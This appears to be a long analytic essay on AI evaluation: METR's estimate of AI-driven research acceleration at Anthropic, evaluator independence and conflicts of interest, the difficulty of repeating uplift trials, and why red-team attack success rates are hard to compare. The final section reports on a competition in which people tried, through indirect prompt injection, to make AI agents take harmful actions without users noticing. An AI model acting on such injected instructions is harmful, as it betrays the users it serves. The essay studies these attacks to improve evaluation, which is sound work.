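From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they had access to data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

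An earlier Anthropic system card put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 on the same kind of index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is well within the margin of error, but outsiders without access to those models could not have made METR's calculation.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, and admitted that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. This admission is valuable, and Anthropic did not prevent it. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

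Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", but accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He argued that publishing the exact causes of the acceleration would give away commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

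The safety reason is serious, but it supports the same cuts as the commercial one, so readers can't tell which reason applies to which passage. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the work and had no confidence in this conclusion. Another expert might well have read the same evidence differently, so this is where publication would have helped most.

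It is also unclear which answer would have suited Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that progress has doubled. But the same finding could embarrass a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. One METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. When a company could benefit from a result in either direction, readers have to check for bias by looking at the terms of the work, not by asking whether the report was flattering.

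### How embedded evaluators negotiated their terms

The November assessment began before Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and McCandlish treats the two as separate. Negotiations over the embedded work show how much the terms depend on who is asking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" within days. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, on October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication.

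Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. One of Reuters' sources said that by October 8 Anthropic's position had shifted in at least some of the talks.

Later that month Anthropic announced three tiers of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes.

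| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What they need for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information | Their findings, without approval. Anthropic can redact, and they can challenge the redactions publicly |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as in tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware and office space, and they have similar access to Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Withholding the architecture seems to go further than the Forum's letter allows, unless Anthropic's own assessors cannot see it either.

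SecureBio started in the first tier, with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. A trial period makes sense for a new partner, who may misunderstand how the models work, but it leaves the evaluator needing Anthropic's approval to publish while it hopes to move up a tier. Anthropic could remove the suspicion that favorable findings help an evaluator move up by stating the criteria in advance and keeping them unrelated to the findings.

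OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments in November 2026. The assessors include Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and people arguing over AEF-1 soon cited its selection as an example.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

In the first of two posts on the Forum, in November 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued that its members have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move between the two. Some people involved in the project then pointed him to AEF-1. In his second post, on December 3, he called the standard full of loopholes and complained that almost all of its 39 references concern AI and that it ignores a large literature on conflicts of interest. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, compared with about one page for the policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many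 medical journals follow.

Bak-Coleman's best-supported criticism is that the checklist covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation, so it misses someone who left last month. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper as relevant. He gives the example of a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR and was credited for work on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist omitted the earlier job. In another case, a consultant who had contributed to the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4o later co-wrote an evaluation of the same model for Transluce, the nonprofit whose head of governance chairs the Forum.

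A possible defence of AEF-1 is that the general duty in section 2.4 to disclose relevant conflicts is broad enough to include past jobs and job offers, even though the checklist has no question about them. One of the people who assessed Anthropic in November was talking to the company about a job, while the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the job talks in its own list of process disclosures, which is Bak-Coleman's source, although the checklist didn't require it to. But the missing entry about OpenAI suggests that evaluators will not always volunteer such information. Adding a specific question to the checklist, with a look-back period, would be an easy fix.

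Disclosure may also not be enough when someone is discussing a job with the developer. A person who hopes to join Anthropic next month has a stronger interest in the outcome than most former employees. An evaluator could move that person to another project until the report is out, or at least have colleagues make the final judgments.

Bak-Coleman's point about competitors applies to control but not to disclosure. Section 2.2 bars a company from controlling its evaluator but doesn't bar its rivals from doing so, so Anthropic could in principle control an organization that evaluates OpenAI. Section 2.4 would still require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and if it still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control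 over Goodfire.

A rival with influence over an assessment could learn OpenAI's secrets, and OpenAI could dismiss a justified criticism as sabotage. These risks exist even though the rival's influence would probably make the assessment harsher, which may seem less dangerous to the public. The Forum's letter is stricter than its standard on this point, because it excludes evaluators that any frontier AI company owns or governs. The signatories do not explain whether a minority stake counts as ownership. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a practical model in their rules for writing medical guidelines, which let a panelist with a tie to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the relevant recommendations.

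To illustrate the remaining gaps, Bak-Coleman invents a pair of siblings who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organization funded by their father's charity. He then evaluates his sister's company, knowing that he would lose future invitations if his report were unfavorable. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would reveal the sister's shares, the father's investment or the brother's fear of losing access.

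Family ties are the simplest of these to add. The Oxford proposal for conference panels excludes people with close family at the company. Donors are more difficult, because an organization that lives on donations may have no way of knowing what each donor owns. METR, for example, raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Such an organization could still ask its largest donors about their stakes in AI companies, publish the answers and name those who refuse. Taking no money from AI companies is a weaker safeguard if a major donor's wealth depends on those companies' value.

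Disclosure forms may be unable to capture an evaluator's fear of losing access, since the evaluator may not notice the fear, let alone report it. METR's experience is somewhat reassuring, because it criticized Anthropic's risk report in May and got deeper access in August. But that is only one case, and METR is the best-known evaluator in the field. If a company quietly dropped an evaluator, the public might never find out.

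The Forum and METR do not seem to have replied publicly to the December post. In its letter, the Forum had already conceded that "far more work" was needed on conditions like those in AEF-1.

### Why independence is hard to buy

Strict independence may exclude the people who know most. AI companies employ much of the available expertise and do most of the research, so a rule barring anyone who has worked for one in the past four years could leave an evaluator with few people able to interpret a training run. The companies also have the evidence, and McCandlish argues that reviewers form a clearer picture when they have more access. METR's calculation with unreleased models supports his argument.

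The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, is cautious about outside assessments. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) treats them as a way to confirm safety claims, bring in an independent method and add expertise, "where appropriate". Those are real benefits, but a developer that decides when an assessment is appropriate can also reject one that might embarrass it.

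A shortage of experts is a better reason to use people with conflicts of interest than to hide those conflicts or let those people decide the outcome. An evaluator could employ a former OpenAI engineer to explain how the training software works but give colleagues without such ties the final say over the conclusions, much as the American cardiologists do. The evaluator would still have the engineer's knowledge, though it would need a few more staff.

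Independent evaluations need funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money". Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* uses the German TÜV organizations, which grew out of steam boiler inspection, as a model and calls for trusted third-party institutions before the first AI disaster. Developers could pay into a common fund, which an independent board would use to assign evaluators. The industry would still bear the cost, but no company could choose a lenient laboratory or stop paying a critical one. The system would then depend on the board's independence, and experts with ties to the industry would want seats on it.

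Poorly designed arrangements could even make matters worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A developer can show a favourable report from a friendly evaluator to customers, courts and regulators, who might have looked more closely without it.

### Why access is not evidence

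Even a fully independent evaluator working inside the company can get the answer wrong. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that the access companies have promised produces useful results.

METR's work at Anthropic shows why an evaluator needs sound methods as well as access. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. An outsider could not have seen those polls, and a careless evaluator might have made them the main finding. METR treated them as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

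Tests of the models themselves have the same limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI systems, told NPR that test results may reveal little outside the test's specific settings. An evaluator with no ties to the developer could still use the three-word gluten script and wrongly pass the soy sauce.

Deeper access can also leave readers with less evidence to examine. METR saw far more at Anthropic than it had for the Frontier Risk Report, but far more of it was redacted. These are only two cases, but the pattern makes sense because the most revealing data are often the most valuable to a competitor.

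A second evaluator would help. If Anthropic gave another organization the same unredacted evidence, and that organization made its own estimate before seeing METR's, the public could compare the two figures without learning any secrets. Close agreement would suggest that the estimate did not depend on METR's own assumptions. If one team estimated an acceleration of 1.3 times and the other 3 times, readers would know how much of the published figure came from interpretation.

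## Can a field study be repeated when the model and its users change?

A second evaluator can check a result by working through the same evidence, but repeating a field study requires new participants. By the time an evaluator has recruited them, the AI system has often changed and people have become better at using it. METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic, had both problems when it tried to follow up on an experiment with programmers.

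### METR's 2025 trial of programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced programmers to list work, such as bug fixes, that was needed on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

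Each programmer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between programmers mattered less than in a trial that assigned each person to one condition. The programmers also listed their tasks before the random assignment, which kept them from making AI look productive by splitting a job into smaller pieces.

The programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. The researchers examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown or for a misleading result. They found evidence that five contributed and that six did not, and could not tell whether the other ten did. They warned that later models might well speed up the same programmers on the same projects.

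METR published the time for each task, so others could test how robust the result is. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the same data support both "19% slower" and "24% more hours". The first figure describes the typical proportional change, while the second gives more weight to long tasks. With a method suited to a sample of 16 people, the interval for the first figure runs from −0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes zero. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the share of tasks on which AI saved time could be anywhere from 2.6% to 82.1%.

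### Why METR changed the design

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the first. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks, but it announced that the results were unreliable and that it was redesigning the study (METR, 2026).

| Group | Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
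| Second trial, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero effect, but some people presented the trial online as proof of an 18% productivity gain. Bowley (2026) tried to correct this misreading in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they left some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

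Holding back such tasks hides the largest benefits. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the programmer submits only the eight tasks on which AI saves the least time, the measured saving will be 10%.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining. Some participants abandoned tasks after learning that they would have to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others used coding agents (AI programs that carry out long jobs by themselves) and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

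METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It relied partly on conversations with participants, which are a weak basis because participants in the first trial had misjudged the effect by about 39 percentage points.

METR is considering several other designs, all with drawbacks. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, but these would be less like ordinary work. Assigning each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would drive away even more of those who dislike working without AI. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to comply.

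METR could also study people's ordinary use of AI without assigning anyone to a group, but then it would have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) treats such an estimate as a "soft upper bound" on the benefit. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its estimate of how much engineers gain from OpenAI's coding tool Codex. That estimate relies on AI judges to assess how long the work would have taken without AI.

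### Does the second trial replicate the first?

Whether the second trial replicates the first depends on what METR wanted to find out. The second trial cannot show whether the AI tools of early 2025 slowed down experienced programmers, because its participants used later tools. But if METR wanted to know whether the tools available at the time speed such programmers up, both trials measure this at different dates, and their results can differ without either being wrong.

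AI's effect on programmers' speed seems to have changed between the trials. The ratio of time with AI to time without it was 0.82 for the returning programmers, compared with 1.19 for everyone in the first trial. If nothing had changed and the two estimates were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time. The trial guidelines set a threshold of 0.005, so the evidence for a change is only suggestive. The gap also doesn't show whether better models or more practised users made the difference. Held-back tasks are unlikely to explain it, since they would have made AI look less helpful.

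The work people do may have changed too. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) explains that people who get AI switch towards the tasks it speeds up. METR therefore defines two measures. Their notation uses *t⁰* and *t¹* for the time each kind of task takes without and with AI, and *x⁰* and *x¹* for how many of each kind people do before and after they get AI.

- Uplift on old tasks = Σ*t⁰x⁰* ÷ Σ*t¹x⁰*, or how many times faster people could do their previous work with AI.
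- Uplift on new tasks = Σ*t⁰x¹* ÷ Σ*t¹x¹*, or how many times longer their present work would take without AI.

Suppose a bug takes a programmer three hours to fix with or without AI, while a prototype takes ten hours without AI and two with it. Before AI, the programmer spends a 40-hour week fixing ten bugs and building one prototype. With AI the same work takes 32 hours, so uplift on old tasks is 40 ÷ 32, or 1.25. But the programmer now fixes eight bugs and builds eight prototypes in the same 40 hours. Without AI this would take 104 hours, so uplift on new tasks is 104 ÷ 40, or 2.6. Neither figure measures the value of the work, because the seven extra prototypes may be worth very little.

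Only 44% of the programmers in the first trial had used Cursor before, so their task lists probably resembled their old work. By the second trial, some told METR that they attempted different kinds of tasks because of AI agents. The second trial therefore shifted partly from the first measure towards the second, but it lacked many of the tasks that AI would have helped with most. It is better described as a later measurement with a changed sample than as a replication.

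### How models, users and comparison groups change

METR's difficulties are common. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. Most worked in the United States at universities or independent research institutions, and only one worked for an AI company. The 16 trials they discussed had a median of 110 participants.

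The interviewers list nine problems and consider only one specific to language models: the system can change during the study without anyone telling the researchers. One interviewee was planning a cybersecurity trial when a publicly available model began to refuse more requests. The model's name stayed the same, but the team could no longer use the earlier version.

A model update is most likely to spoil the comparison between groups if some participants get it before others. Studies that last for months are more likely to be affected by an update than laboratory studies that take an afternoon. A team that wants to repeat the study a year later may find that the company has withdrawn the model.

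Even if a company preserved an old model, a repeated study would differ from the original because users change. One interviewee expected complete beginners to gain little from AI at first and perhaps succeed with it after six months of practice. This makes a single trial hard to use in deciding whether to release a model. The trial measures what people can do with the model now, but the developer needs to know what they will be able to do after a few years of experience with AI.

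The comparison group also changes. In a drug trial, people in the control group usually can't get the drug, but in an uplift trial they can open a chatbot at home. McCaslin and colleagues point out that even permitted search engines increasingly contain AI. On tasks without AI, METR let its programmers use search engines, some of which used AI in the background. People who seldom work without AI may also get worse at doing so, which would make AI seem more helpful by comparison. A participant in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

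Researchers can respond by measuring what people now normally do. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI in medicine, includes an April 2026 experiment in which 101 physicians each worked through six cases: two without AI, two with a chat interface to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including commercial medical AI. The unrestricted cases give later teams a record of ordinary practice at the time, even if physicians eventually refuse to work without AI.

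Participants also influence each other. A student with a chatbot may pass on its advice to a classmate in the comparison group, which would narrow the gap between the groups. Researchers can prevent this by separating students, but they learn less about a real classroom from studying isolated students.

### Studies that depend on one company

Many field studies need a company's staff, customers or data. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. The researchers spent a year designing the experiment with the company, and participants worked on real problems from their own units. Another team could repeat it exactly only if Procter & Gamble agreed and those problems were still unsolved.

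*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* used realistic consulting tasks that researchers and the Boston Consulting Group developed for 758 knowledge workers. A team that had those tasks could give them to consultants at another firm.

Outsiders may not even learn what a private study involved. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected three of the 16 trials to remain unpublished for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that readers of developers' reports on their models often cannot tell whether participants had a day or a week for a task.

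### The laboratory trial of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that guarded against many of these problems. The trial tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work similar to the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that used safer substitutes for dangerous materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

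Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, so that the groups began with similar skills. The two groups worked in separate spaces on laptops that blocked messaging, and the internet group's laptops also blocked AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, but leaving them out did not change any conclusions.

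The researchers preregistered their main outcome, completion of all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus). They registered a fuller analysis plan after the trial had begun but before they knew who was in which group. They used that plan to replace the original statistical test with one better suited to small numbers, because so few people had succeeded. They also lowered the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received too little material to reach it. Both changes could have affected the result, but the researchers disclosed them and made them without knowing which group would benefit.

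Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference. A larger share of AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the others), but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.059 in a one-sided test for a benefit).

Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

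The researchers describe the average benefit as probably modest, which fairly summarizes the central estimate, but the interval also includes a doubling of success. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, AI has about a 13% chance of at least doubling success. The estimate is also exploratory, because the researchers chose the statistical model after seeing how few people had finished.

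Participants in the trial could switch between models, and they gained access to GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. The result therefore applies to access to the leading models of that summer, not to a single AI system, and a later team would struggle to provide the same mix even if every model were still available.

A different test can also make a similar group of people look far more dangerous. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI. The paper calls them 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. The result is consistent with the laboratory trial, because a beginner may get the right answer from a chatbot and still contaminate the cells.

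### How many participants a clear answer needs

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates: 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Experts and forecasters had predicted lower rates of 12% and 27%, which would have required about 115 people per group. The actual rate without AI was 6.6%, and detecting a difference in such a rare outcome requires many more participants.

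The usual approximation for the number of people per group is

*n* = (*z₁* + *z₂*)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates, *z₁* depends on the significance threshold, and *z₂* depends on the desired chance of detecting the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% at a two-sided threshold of 0.05, the formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.062 + 0.115) ÷ 0.066², or about 320.

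| Success rates to distinguish | People per group at 0.05 | People per group at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% and 40.4%, as planned | 70 | 110 |
| 55.3% and 68.8%, as observed for growing cells | 200 | 340 |
| 6.6% and 13.2%, a doubling of the observed rate | 320 | 540 |

The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A second trial of the same size would probably be inconclusive too, even if AI did double the odds. Participants in the first trial could each spend 156 hours in the laboratory, or about 24,000 hours in total. A trial with 320 people per group would need about 100,000 hours, and one with 540 per group about 170,000.

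Researchers could instead choose a more common outcome. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of AI users than of the others had completed 21 of them. Measuring steps can show whether AI helps beginners get further, and it requires fewer participants. But people who get further can still fail to produce a virus, so this measure is less direct evidence of the danger.

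*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues against seeking statistical power at all. After trying out a protocol with volunteers, the researchers concluded that describing in detail how AI changes what people do is more useful, because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Detailed description can reveal why people fail. In the trial of novices, for example, models often gave wrong DNA sequences. However, companies make yes-or-no decisions about releasing models, and they cannot learn from a description of a few volunteers whether AI has doubled the success rate.

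### The search for a true replication

No independent team seems to have published a direct replication of an AI field study, meaning one with the same kind of people, task and system. Several studies come close in different ways.

Earlier research had found that AI raised productivity in technical support for businesses, where conversations are long and complex. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The service process there is different, so a different result would not have refuted the earlier one. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) reports a series of randomized experiments with millions of users at one online retailer. Repeating a study within one company can show that a result was not a fluke, but not that it holds at other companies.

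Other researchers have repeated the analysis without collecting new data. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reproduced the results of six experiments. They needed the original code because the published account left out some of the data cleaning and some of the reasons for excluding participants.

Repeating a study with new people is already practical outside field settings. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) repeated its own online experiment with 667 new participants. They solved fraction problems either with or without GPT-5, and then both groups solved more without it. The repeat also fixed a flaw in the experiment by testing participants' arithmetic beforehand. Each participant earned $3.40 for a session of about 15 minutes, for a total of less than $2,300. By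 comparison, the 246 tasks in METR's first trial would have cost about $74,000 at $150 an hour.

Researchers also have little incentive to repeat an old study. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that reviewers ask why a team did not try another model, as if the team could simply rerun a benchmark. A team that has to recruit new participants anyway will probably choose the latest model.

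### Comparing the remedies

Paskov and colleagues collect nine proposals from their interviewees. Some would improve a single trial. For example, researchers could offer an "amnesty" afterwards so that control participants can admit to using AI. Four measures would help most with repeating a study, and they solve different problems.

| Remedy | What it helps to settle | What can still go wrong | Who has to cooperate |
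|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model version | Whether a model update caused the difference | Users gain experience, and most customers move to newer models | The developer, which must keep serving the old version |
| Repeated waves | How the effect changes over time | Models, users and tasks change together, so the cause is unclear | Funders, and participants willing to work without AI |
| Several sites at once | Whether the result holds for other people and workplaces | The result may not apply to the next model | Teams that can start at the same time |
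| Shared protocol | Whether different methods caused the difference | Every team repeats the same mistake | Researchers who agree on tasks, comparison groups and scoring |

Repeating a study in waves is attractive when a product changes quickly. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes small, frequent trials for an AI tutor in school science, and says that evidence should be "version-aware and updated through replication". But 30.7% of the pupils in its trial did not take the final test. If this happens in every wave, adding more waves will not remove the resulting bias.

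An evaluator can learn more from a repeat study by including the old model, unchanged, alongside the new one. Suppose the first trial of the meal planner raised menu safety by 6 points compared with cookbooks and a search engine. A year later, the evaluator assigns new participants to the old chatbot, the new chatbot, or cookbooks and a search engine. The old chatbot now raises safety by 9 points and the new one by 13. The 4-point gap between the chatbots is due to the new version. The old chatbot's 3-point rise must have another cause, such as more skilled users or a comparison group that has lost practice with cookbooks. Including the old chatbot as a third group requires 50% more participants, but without it the evaluator would see only a rise from 6 to 13 points and could not tell how much of it was due to the new version.

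Running the novice trial at several sites would help more than running another wave. Four laboratories with about 77 people in each group would together have 308 per group, close to the 320 needed to detect a doubling. They would need to use the same tasks and scoring rules to combine their results. They could also check whether the effect differed between laboratories.

Companies could make some field studies much cheaper. They often release a product in stages because they cannot serve everyone at once. If the order of release is unrelated to people's skill or motivation, researchers can compare those who have the product with those still waiting. Nobody has to give up AI they already use, but the company does have to share its data.

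All of these plans need preparation. If a developer agrees to keep a model available for six months, a second team that waits for the first results may spend most of that time getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. The second team should therefore have its protocol, funding and participants ready before the first trial ends.

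## Can red-team results be compared between teams and systems?

Suppose one red team gets the meal-planning chatbot to recommend a forbidden ingredient in 20% of its attempts, and another team does so in 10% of its attempts on a rival chatbot. A buyer can't conclude from these rates that the rival is twice as safe, because the first team may have been more skilled, had more time, or counted doubtful recipes that the second team did not.

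Both figures are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts, or of goals, on which a red team makes a system break its rules. Developers and researchers often cite these rates as evidence that one model is safer than another or that an update has worked.

### What the rate depends on

Red teams work in very different ways. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and found 13 ways they vary. Testers ranged from members of the public to licensed professionals. They had between thirty minutes and two weeks, and worked for a fixed fee, for prize money or to contribute to AI safety. Instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and some didn't define what would count as harmful.

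Feffer and colleagues then tested how much the instructions alone matter, using programs instead of people. They turned five real sets of instructions into 45 versions, gave them all to the same attacking model, and had it attack five models, which produced 20,812 usable results. The attacker succeeded 21.7% of the time with instructions that included examples and 14.4% without. It succeeded 15.1% of the time with instructions that defined the harm and 18.7% without. These gaps may have other causes, because the examples and definitions came from only five original sets, which also differed in other ways.

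The evidence is better for the kind of harm named in the instructions, which the researchers varied deliberately. They estimated that a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies or divides the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Both figures are rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five models. Still, they suggest that the results of two teams looking for different harms could differ almost as much as one team's results on two models.

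In a case study of bias against women, *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) found that which model looked fairest depended on which model the red team used to write its attacks. Results also depend on the number of rounds and the target's access to tools, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). These influences make results hard to compare between teams because, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria.

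### Attempts and goals

An attack that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Evaluators could honestly report either figure for the same attack on the same system, so they have to say which rate they are reporting and how many tries they allowed.

Readers cannot reliably convert between the average success rate per try and the share of goals achieved after many tries. If a red team has 100 goals, with a 10% chance per try on ten of them and no chance on the rest, its average success rate is 1% per try. After 100 tries at each goal, it will have achieved about ten goals, or 10%. If every goal had a 1% chance per try, it would have achieved about 63%.

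*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which the share of attempts that succeeded was far lower than the share of goals achieved. In the competition, 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 by trying to make AI agents take harmful actions without the user noticing. Against Claude Opus 4.5, only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeded, but participants achieved 13 of their 37 goals, or 35.1%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded and participants achieved all 37 goals. If Opus had been equally vulnerable on every goal and participants had spread their attempts evenly, they would have achieved about 30 goals at a 0.5% success rate. Either Opus was more vulnerable on some goals than on others, or participants gave up early on the goals they didn't achieve.

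A red-team success rate depends on how an "attempt" is defined. In the study by Dziemian and colleagues, participants could look at a model's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times. The overall success rate was 3.2% if calculated from all attempts, as Dziemian and colleagues did, or 12.8% if calculated from submissions.

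Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds a similar ambiguity in Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. The report gives four failures among 328 prompts, but Anthropic collected five answers to each prompt. Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which is the figure that matters to someone who receives one answer at a time.

### Two conditions for a fair comparison

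In Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a group of Microsoft employees sets out when two attack success rates support a conclusion about safety. They treat each rate as an estimate of some underlying probability, and set two conditions:

- Conceptual coherence: the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. In medicine, nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part.
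- Measurement validity: each rate must be an accurate estimate of its underlying probability.

To meet the first condition, evaluators have to write down what counts as success, which harmful goals the test represents, and what resources and information the attacker has. For the meal planner, success might mean getting a recipe that contains a declared allergen, the goals might be those of a careless or hostile user, and the attacker might have an ordinary account and one hour. A second team that gives its attackers a week is measuring a different probability, even if it uses the same goals.

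Chouldechova and colleagues found that some comparisons in well-known studies fail one condition or the other. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an older method. But the new method was given 392 answers per request and counted as successful if any one of them succeeded, while the older method was given only one answer. A success rate of 1% per answer becomes 98% per request when there are 392 answers. The two percentages therefore don't show which method is better.

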